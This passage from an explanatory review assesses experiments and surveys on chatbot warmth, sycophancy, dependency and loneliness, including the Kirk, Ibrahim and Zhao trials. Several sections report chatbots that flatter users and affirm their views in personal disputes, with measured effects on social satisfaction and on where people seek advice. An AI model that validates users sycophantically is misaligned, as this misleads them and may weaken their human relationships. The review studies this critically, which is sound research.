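where b was positive, and the terms with λ² and λ³ typically had negative coefficients. For small positive values of λ, the first term dominates and the outcome rises. As λ approaches 1, the other two grow faster and pull it down again. The trial had no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the exact position of the peak is a guess by the curve.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort many people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that shows a lot of emotion or claims to have had personal experiences may put people off similarly. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

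Given the shape of the curve, the headline figures probably understate the effect of moderate warmth, because the warm group in the main comparison pools λ = 0.5 with λ = 1. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.27, where the curve is rising, so making such a model a little warmer would probably make people more attached to it.

Some outcomes did not peak. Helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold chatbots, and the belief that AI really is conscious rose linearly with λ. So a chatbot can be warmer than people like and still change their beliefs about AI more than a moderately warm one does.

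### The number needed to harm

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so the researchers also classified individuals. They estimated whether each participant's liking (daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and wanting (weekly separation distress) rose or fell over the month, which gives four profiles.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | Aligned engagement: 45.2% | Dependency: 23.0% |
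| **Wanting fell** | Satiation: 13.8% | Aligned disengagement: 18.1% |

They then calculated the number needed to harm, which doctors use to express the risk of a treatment. It is the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

About one more person in every 23 had the dependency profile with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. This difference of 4.3 percentage points, together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the profile, against 21% with a cold one. For a warm chatbot with emotional topics, compared with a cold one with political topics, the difference was about one more person in every 11, or roughly 27% against 18%. Both estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval from almost no additional people to one in 12 for the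 first comparison, and from one in 30 to one in 7 for the second.

"Harm" and "dependency" are strong words for what these profiles measure. A participant would have the dependency profile if her liking slipped from 70 to 69 over the month and her sadness stayed at 20 for three Fridays, then rose to 30 on the last one because the study was ending. She need not have lost control of her use, neglected anything or suffered, which are the signs of problematic use that Dolan lists. But someone who enjoys the chatbot more each week and can hardly bear to be without it counts as showing aligned engagement.

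The classification also makes warm chatbots look worse because their ratings started high and drifted down, while those of cold chatbots drifted up. People with a warm chatbot were therefore more likely to be classified as "liking fell", even if warmth had no effect on wanting. Some of the additional cases may be people for whom the novelty wore off, which is fairly harmless.

The statistical model also pulls each person's estimated trend towards the average. Average separation distress rose, mainly because of the last week, so people whose own answers showed no clear trend probably tended to be placed in the "wanting rose" row.

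The number needed to harm of 23 also can't show that daily use is riskier than a single session. It describes the added risk of warmth among people who all used a chatbot every weekday. The single-session participants have no profile to compare, because one conversation can't show a trend.

### Health and the choice of topic

The trial found no detectable effect of warmth on psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

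These intervals are narrow, so if four weeks of warmth had changed average emotional health by even a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial would very probably have detected it. This is much better evidence than the usual null result from a small study, but it covers only one month and compares one kind of chatbot with another.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among people who had only one session, the topic had no such effect a month later. This looks like a small cumulative effect, but recency may explain it here too, because participants filled in the health questionnaires on the last day, after their usual conversation. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a failing marriage may well describe the past weeks more gloomily than someone who has been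 arguing about rail fares. Group L would show how much of the difference a single conversation can produce.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. Compared with the single-session participants, people who had daily political conversations had better emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had emotional ones were about the same. The paper gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for that difference, but 0.09 is so close to the lower end that one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The benefit of daily political conversations also remains uncertain because this is again a comparison between the two studies.

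### Agreement without extra warmth

Steering made the chatbot both warmer and more sycophantic, so either trait could have produced the attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating sycophancy. In five studies with 3,075 people in the United States, they gave GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style in every condition and varied only how it responded to the user's views.

The sycophantic version affirmed them. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any remaining validating phrases. The neutral version was therefore less warm than an ordinary chatbot, much as the model at λ = −1 was colder than the unsteered model. Two of the studies also had a challenging version, which pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

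In the first study, which involved no conversations, 228 people said what support they would want when seeking advice on a personal situation. They wanted understanding (by 0.77 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical information equally from both.

In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with a chatbot. They felt the sycophantic version gave them more understanding (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more validation (by 0.73) than the neutral one, but no more information. Agreement alone was therefore enough to give people the kind of support they mainly look for from friends and family.

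The third study tested how one such conversation affects the next conversation with a friend. Its 592 participants first named someone they would normally turn to. Compared with participants who then talked to the neutral chatbot, those who talked to the sycophantic one expected that making this person understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (by 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

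These are acute effects on expectations, measured right after the conversation. Nobody checked whether the participants later talked to the friend or how that conversation went.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups had a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of a chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long.

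People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The difference, 0.2 standard deviations, is what would result if one person in five lowered their answer by one point. The time people spent with others did not change.

The result deserves some caution because the researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and three of their four primary outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Those three were how understood people felt by other people, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, and whether they rated themselves above the average person.

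It is also unclear which chatbot caused the difference in satisfaction, because the group without a chatbot did not answer the surveys that measured it during the three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot may have had no effect, and the neutral one, which offered people other points of view on their quarrels, may have made them happier with their friends.

The difference also doesn't show that dissatisfaction accumulated. It is an average over three weeks, and it could have been just as large after one conversation. The third study can't settle this because it measured expectations about a single conversation, not satisfaction. A group L in the three-week study, with one sycophantic conversation on the last day, would have shown how much of the difference a single such conversation can produce.

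Ibrahim and colleagues propose that the chatbot changed people's standard of comparison. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis this narrowing accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the trial randomly assigned only the chatbot, so the narrowing may not have caused the drop. People who are unhappy with their friends for some other reason will also tend to say that their friends don't understand them.

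The researchers tested a rival explanation, that a chatbot which takes the user's side in every quarrel makes the other people look worse. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not lead participants to blame the other person more. This is evidence against an immediate effect, but resentment could still build up over twelve conversations.

#### A shift that came early

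Only one primary outcome changed, which was where people would go for advice. Every group preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version. This shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks.

The effect "persisted" only in the sense that it was still there while people kept using the chatbot. Each conversation may have had an effect that faded within days until the next one renewed it, or the first few conversations may have changed people's preferences for good. The weekly scores would look the same in both cases. A recovery group would distinguish them, since a renewed effect would disappear soon after people stopped using the chatbot. The scores do suggest that the effect did not keep growing, at least not over three weeks.

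#### The one thing that grew

Of the ratings participants gave after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot increased over time. It rose slightly with the neutral version and more steeply with the sycophantic one. The other ratings, such as mood, stayed level or fell slightly.

The chatbot kept no memory between its twelve conversations with each participant, so any effect that had built up by the third week must have come from changes in the participants. They may have learned to explain themselves in a way that the chatbot handled well, or come to trust it. Some of the rise could also have come from participants who felt misunderstood and left, although that would not easily explain why it was steeper in one randomised group than in the other. This is the study's best evidence of a cumulative effect, but the effect is small, and feeling understood is not harmful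 in itself.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, participants felt less understood as the month went on, even though half of them had a chatbot with notes about them. The trials differ in so many ways (the model, the topics, the questions, the country) that the reason for the different results is unknown. Until it is known, neither result is a safe basis for predicting what another chatbot will do.

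Both programmes tested whether some people were more susceptible than others. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether vulnerable groups reacted differently to particular chatbot features, and found no differences that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the three-week study, the effects on the primary outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. Such differences are hard to detect, so people with weaker social ties may still be at greater risk.

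In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabelled, for three turns each and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

That is a first impression, and first impressions of warmth weakened by more than half within twenty sessions. The preference for agreement may fade less, since the sycophantic chatbot's lead in making people feel understood grew over three weeks. Researchers could test this by offering people the same choice again after a month.

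## Comparing use with no use, and stopping

These trials mostly compare one chatbot with another. If a warm chatbot and a cold one kept people from their friends equally often, comparing the two would show no difference. Researchers can detect that kind of harm only with a zero-dose group, whose members don't use a chatbot.

What such a group shows depends on what its members do instead. Suppose that Daniel's loneliness after a month, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be 50 if he spent his late evenings with the chatbot, 54 if he watched videos and 42 if he phoned his brother. The chatbot makes him 4 points less lonely than videos would, and 8 points lonelier than phone calls would. If he would have phoned on a share p of those evenings and watched videos on the rest, and the effects simply average out, his loneliness without the chatbot would be

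54 − 12p

This is below 50 if p is more than a third. So the chatbot is bad for Daniel if he would otherwise have phoned his brother on more than one evening in three.

### Harmful compared with what?

In the 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual), so it is not a fixed property of the chatbot. To learn how chatbots affect society, researchers should compare chatbot use with what people would have done instead.

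Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* in which people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they were right, and less willing to apologise, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But in one of the experiments, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people's friends would be less critical, so the study cannot show that people apologise less after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a friend.

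The choice of comparison also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people to harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise".

The logic is sound, and Tappin does not present it as new. The best evidence that it matters in practice comes from an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). As Tappin describes it, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 and with the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. So GPT-3 looks helpful compared with YouTube but has no advantage over a stranger.

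A developer usually has to choose between two versions of a chatbot, so the right comparison is with another chatbot rather than with no use. According to Knowledge at Wharton, De Freitas and colleagues compared chatbots with different instructions. A deliberately useless one did not affect loneliness, a helpful one reduced it slightly, and one that was also empathetic and friendly reduced it most. A sycophantic chatbot might be better than brooding alone but worse than another version the company could easily release.

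Long-term use poses a harder problem because earlier conversations can change the alternative. If Daniel stops phoning his brother, his brother may eventually stop expecting calls. From then on, the alternative to the chatbot on any given evening is a video, and the chatbot looks 4 points better than that, even though Daniel is lonelier than he would have been without it. Tappin notes a similar problem across society, where the friend you would have called may also be busy with a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to compare whole histories of use, not single evenings.

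### Word games, a stranger and ordinary life

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a similar pastime, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health on any of the weekly surveys.

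This is weak evidence that Replika is harmless. With about 78 people per group, the trial would reliably detect only differences of around 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice the difference in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Comparing the groups also can't show whether Replika makes people lonelier by taking time away from others, because the control group spent the same ten minutes a day on word games.

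The groups did differ on one measure. Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. Replika may have made them more sociable or left them wanting company. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had continued to use it, while 62% of the other group had continued with the word games.

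Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also believed it had helped their social lives more. But they did not score higher on a separate questionnaire about social health, so a user's belief that a chatbot has helped is not strong evidence that it has.

Li's 2025 University of British Columbia thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, compared a chatbot with a person. Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues later published the trial in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

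UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around 9%. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence diary. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing, but these acute effects did not make them less lonely over two weeks.

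Sam failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to Petrova (2026) in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. The students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. The pairs had met briefly in person before they began, and a third of those who texted a student exchanged contact details at the end. A new acquaintance is the wrong comparison for someone who would otherwise have watched television. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and Dunn thinks chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people.

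In by far the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that people found the conversations pleasant.

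This comes closest to the comparison that Tappin wants. But these people talked to an AI because researchers had asked them to, and they may have given up different things to do it than people who choose to. They also knew what the researchers had asked of them. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so the effect may be small for any one person.

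These trials only partly support Tappin's argument. The chatbot looked worse when compared with ordinary life or another student than when compared with word games or a diary. But the same kind of comparison can give different results. Tappin cites an experiment in which GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than journaling did, whereas Sam had no such advantage after two weeks. PsyPost describes a study in which students who followed a programme of regular conversations with Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than students with access to ordinary counselling and health events. The results probably also depend on the type of chatbot, how the conversations are structured and when the effects are measured.

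### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular users to stop using AI. According to Zhao, as reported in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026), many earlier experiments had asked people to start using AI, while the team wanted to study sustained use.

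The 625 participants lived in the United States, had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to avoid all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep drop-out similar in the two groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

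Most of these people were more like Ruth than Daniel. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). That is about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The 14-day group also reported more social support (by 0.10) and more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18). In the daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of people they dealt with widened during the break. Working time, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

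When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. About 8% said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If Ruth asked a colleague about her spreadsheet instead of the chatbot, they might end up having lunch together. Testing the chatbot's answers would not detect that she had missed this kind of contact by using it.

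### Is this recovery?

Toxicologists compare a recovery group with controls that never received the chemical, but Zhao and colleagues had no group that had never used AI. They could show that people who stopped using AI became less lonely than people who soon went back to it, but they could not show whether the loneliness of those who stopped returned to what it would have been without AI.

If loneliness had stayed the same after people stopped using AI, it might still have caused harm that two weeks of stopping could not undo. An improvement after stopping also doesn't prove that starting caused the problem. Someone whose car is in the garage for two weeks may get to know a colleague by asking for lifts, even if buying the car hadn't made them lonelier.

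Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). This gap is not clearly larger than the average gap over four surveys during the break. But if AI use causes loneliness through an effect that builds up and fades, the gap should have shrunk once people went back to their old habits.

The table applies the earlier formula for simple build-up. It assumes that the effect of daily use had levelled off before the break, that the average gap over the four surveys was 0.10, and that everyone then resumed their usual use.

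| Half-life of the effect | Loneliness due to AI before the break | Gap at the end of the break | Gap two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 14 days | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 90 days | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

A half-life of two days fits badly, because the gap should have vanished by the follow-up. A half-life of 90 days fits well, but only if AI had made the average user lonelier by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. A half-life of 14 days predicts half the observed gap. This is still consistent with the data, because the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30 for the follow-up result.

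Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while the number of minutes they used it each day made no detectable difference. This would fit an effect that builds up over months or years. But the researchers did not assign account age, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways.

### Why the benefit may have lasted

The 14-day group may never have returned to its old level of AI use. At the follow-up, it reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. People may have overstated how much they had cut down, they may have used other assistants less, or there may have been too few records to detect a real difference.

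New habits are another plausible explanation. Someone who has started asking a colleague for advice may keep doing so after ChatGPT is available again. The effect would then last because the person's relationships had changed, regardless of how quickly the influence of earlier conversations fades.

Expectation could produce the same results. There is no placebo for a break from ChatGPT, and people who have given it up for two weeks may expect to feel closer to others and be proud of having managed it. At the follow-up, the 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. Expectation could also affect the reports of meeting more people, because participants counted those meetings themselves.

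The groups also differed in pay and drop-out. People earned $80 for completing the 14-day break and $5.71 for the one-day break, and 85.9% of the 14-day group finished the last survey of the break, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose social lives were improving, their absence would make the 14-day break look better than it was. The researchers got similar estimates when they adjusted for drop-out, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

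A further trial could separate some of these explanations by paying a third group the same $80 to give up something else for two weeks, such as streaming video. This group would also have a challenge to complete and a reason to expect some benefit. If their loneliness fell by as much as the AI group's, the improvement would have little to do with AI. The researchers could also keep half of the AI group off AI for another month. If the benefit lasted equally well in both halves, that would suggest it came from new habits or expectation. If it faded only in the half that went back to AI, renewed use would be the likely reason.

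## When people choose their own dose

A toxicologist decides how much of a chemical each rat gets. Outside a few trials, people decide for themselves how much they use a chatbot, often for reasons related to how they feel. A graph of their wellbeing against minutes of use therefore compares different people who wanted different doses. It may look just like a dose–response curve, but a dose–response curve shows what a larger dose does to similar people.

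If heavy users are unhappier, the chatbot may be making them unhappy. Unhappy people may also turn to the chatbot more (reverse causation), or something else may cause both the heavy use and the unhappiness (confounding). For example, someone who loses a job has more time to chat and more reason to feel low. All three explanations can apply to the same person at the same time.

### How a harmless product can look toxic

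In this invented example, 1,000 people have access to a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. The 580 who are not lonely score 30 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, and the 420 who are lonely score 60. The lonely people use the chatbot more.

| Minutes a day | People who are not lonely | Lonely people | Average loneliness | Average if the chatbot helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
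| 10 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 | 45 | 39 |
| 60 | 40 | 200 | 55 | 43 |

Average loneliness rises with each level of use, from 35 among people who never use the chatbot to 55 among those who use it for an hour a day. A regulator who mistook this for a dose–response curve might limit everyone to ten minutes a day, but the limit would not make anyone less lonely.

The last column assumes that every ten minutes of daily use lowers a person's loneliness by 2 points. The heaviest users then benefit most but still look worst. A harmful chatbot may also look safe if the people it harms tend to give it up, because the remaining heavy users are those who tolerate it well.

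In this example, researchers could easily correct for the problem by comparing people who were equally lonely before they started using the chatbot. If the chatbot has no effect, the lonely people will score 60 at every dose. In practice, though, researchers often study people who have already used chatbots for a year or more, and nobody recorded how lonely they were beforehand.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

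In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants could talk for longer if they liked, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

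#### What chance decided

In the analysis that followed each person through the weekly surveys, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people per mode, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. It is therefore fairly good evidence against large effects of voice or topic over a month, but it could have missed a difference like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in satisfaction.

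A second analysis in the first version of the paper did show differences between the conditions, but its figures are inconsistent. It lists 981 observations and 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, when there should be fewer degrees of freedom than observations. The figures would fit if the software had treated five surveys from each person as coming from five separate people, since 981 × 5 is 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated coefficients leaves 4,896. In that case the margins of error are too narrow. The correct margins would be about twice as wide if people's answers correlate at 0.8 from one survey to the next.

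The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports that voice was associated with better emotional wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". Adjusting for duration undoes part of the study's randomisation. If voice keeps people talking longer, someone who talks for ten minutes may be an average participant, while someone who types for ten minutes may be unusually lonely. Comparing the two would favour voice even if voice had no effect on wellbeing.

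#### What the participants decided

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and problematic use, regardless of mode or topic. The companion paper found a similar pattern among ordinary ChatGPT users, where roughly the top tenth by use showed more signs of dependence.

This part of the trial is an observational study. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, so the heavy users were a minority who wanted more than that. The researchers did not control why they wanted more. The companion paper reports that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes, which suggests that at least some of their problems preceded the chatbot.

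No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely on average. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so uneven drop-out could have biased even the randomised comparisons.

### Once a day and several times a day

The largest survey is *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). In April and May 2025, 20,847 adults answered questions about their AI use and completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment for social and demographic differences, daily users scored higher than people who did not use AI.

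| Use of AI | People | Points above non-users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1,053 | 1.08 | 0.55 to 1.62 |
| Several times a day | 1,099 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

Perlis and colleagues conclude that greater use went with more depressive symptoms. Daily users did score higher than non-users. But people who used AI several times a day scored 0.22 points lower than people who used it once a day. If depression rose with the dose, they should have scored higher. From the two intervals, the difference could plausibly be anything from about 1 point lower to half a point higher, so the data don't show whether symptoms rise or fall between these two levels of use.

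One explanation is that people use AI for different things. In this survey, Ruth, who uses AI for her spreadsheets, would be in the heavier group, and Daniel, who talks to it every night about his divorce, would be in the lighter one. An expert who commented on the survey for the Science Media Centre also wanted to know whether people had used AI for emotional advice, for information or to improve their writing. The survey did ask about work, school and personal use, and the link with depression was clearest for personal use, but that category can include both asking for recipes and talking about despair.

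The average difference is also small. Doctors commonly consider a change on the PHQ-9 meaningful for a patient when it reaches about 5 points. Frequent users did have 29% higher odds of at least moderate symptoms, and the odds were 50% higher in people aged 45 to 64, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. It quotes the researchers as calling the associations "generally modest". They ask for further work on whether AI is the cause. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether the depression or the daily use came first.

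### More use and higher wellbeing

Stanford researchers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They found that people who used it more intensively had higher wellbeing. But those who said they mainly used it for companionship had lower wellbeing than the others, especially if they used it intensively and told it a lot about themselves.

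So one survey produced two graphs with opposite slopes. A researcher who recorded only the overall intensity of use would conclude that Character.AI is good for people, while one who recorded only companionship use would conclude that it is bad for them. Neither slope is necessarily an effect of the product. People with fewer friends were more likely to use it for company, and they tend to score worse on wellbeing anyway because the measure included loneliness, social support and belonging. The heavy users may have scored well because people the product didn't suit had already stopped using it.

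It is also unclear who counts as a companionship user. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Of the 237 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation the researchers classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, in which a person may write to a "boyfriend" as part of a story.

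Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a news summary of the study, states that people with small social networks felt lonelier after they sought emotional support from chatbots. The word "after" suggests a sequence that a single survey could not show. The headline also goes further than the data, because Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the link between companionship use and wellbeing differed for people with small networks.

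### Surveys that follow the same people

Researchers can learn more about the order of events by surveying the same people repeatedly. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

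The researchers found influence in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness, but on different measures. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. They also used chatbots more after feeling less connected on a broader questionnaire, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection on that questionnaire. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and more surprising that AI may then add to their loneliness.

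The surprising direction has weaker support. A single question may pick up a change that a slower-moving questionnaire misses, or the result may be chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. The surveys were four months apart, so an effect that fades within days would be hard to detect. Knowing the order of events also doesn't rule out confounding. If Daniel's divorce begins in March, he may use the chatbot more in April and be lonelier in August, after his old friends have taken sides. The researchers tracked life events to account for such cases, but a list of events won't include everything that could affect both chatbot use and loneliness.

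*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, found a different result. People who asked ChatGPT for advice more often were lonelier and had lower wellbeing at a given moment, but the link did not appear in changes over time. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. The findings are also consistent with lonely people simply asking for more advice.

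Other researchers studied Replika through its users' Reddit posts. They matched users with similar people who did not use the app and compared how the two groups' writing changed. Replika users came to write more about other people and expressed more grief, but also wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 users described the app as a source of emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but there were also reports of some users relying on it too much or withdrawing.

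Comparing changes is better than comparing levels, because a person who has always been gloomy doesn't distort the result. But it works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the app. Someone who installs Replika after a death in the family would have written more about grief anyway. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they find a forum where others do.

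### The same argument about psychotherapy

"The dose–effect relationship in psychotherapy", published by Kenneth Howard and colleagues in 1986, combined data on 2,431 patients from three decades and treated therapy sessions as doses. About half the patients had measurably improved after 8 sessions, and about three quarters after 26. The share who had improved rose steeply at first and then flattened, much like the response to many drugs as the dose increases.

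William Stiles and David Shapiro replied in 1989 with a paper called "Abuse of the drug metaphor in psychotherapy process-outcome research". They objected that therapists and patients respond to how the treatment is going, adding whatever seems needed and stopping when things have improved enough, so the amount of therapy is partly a result of the patient's progress.

In a made-up example, every therapy session lowers a patient's distress by 1 point, and patients stop when they reach 5. Anna starts at 10 and needs 5 sessions, while Ben starts at 20 and needs 15. Both end at 5, so the number of sessions has no relation to the final score, even though every session worked. If the clinic allows only 10 sessions, Ben ends at 10, and the patient who had more therapy ends up with more distress.

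In a 2009 study of more than 4,600 therapy patients, Baldwin and colleagues found that those who had fewer sessions improved faster. A single curve fitted to all patients hides this, because people who recover fast leave early.

Shapiro also helped to solve this problem by assigning the number of sessions at random. In a trial published in 1994, he and his colleagues gave 117 depressed people either 8 or 16 sessions. Overall, 16 were no better than 8, but people with severe depression did gain from the longer treatment. The right dose depended on the person's need, as Stiles and Shapiro had argued, and randomisation made it possible to measure by how much.

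People's need probably affects how much they use a chatbot even more than it affects how much therapy they get. A therapist's schedule and fees limit sessions, and most patients go once a week. A chatbot is available even at three in the morning, when the people using it are often struggling.

### Asking people to use it more

Researchers can't force thousands of people to use a chatbot for exactly 20 minutes a day, but they can randomly choose whom to ask. Suppose the people they ask have personal conversations on 18 of 28 days, everyone else has them on 3, and the people they asked end the month 1.5 points lonelier. Then

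effect per extra day = difference in loneliness / difference in days = 1.5 / 15 = 0.1 points

The calculation is valid even though people chose whether to comply, because it compares everyone who was asked with everyone who wasn't. It needs some assumptions:

- The request really changes how much people use the chatbot.
- It affects loneliness only through that use.
- It doesn't lead anyone to use the chatbot less.

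The answer also applies only to people who change their use when asked, so it can't describe someone who would talk to a chatbot for three hours a day whatever researchers said.

The French trial that found an increase in loneliness worked this way. In their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) made the effect of the request itself the main result. This was the cautious choice, since they relied on people's own reports of how many days they had complied. The second assumption is the doubtful one, because the request was to talk every day about experiences, feelings, goals and concerns. Fréget told Osmonbekov that conversations with AI may prolong rumination, but a person who thinks about their worries every day for a month may ruminate without any AI. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a notebook would help to separate the effect of the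 AI from the effect of daily reflection.

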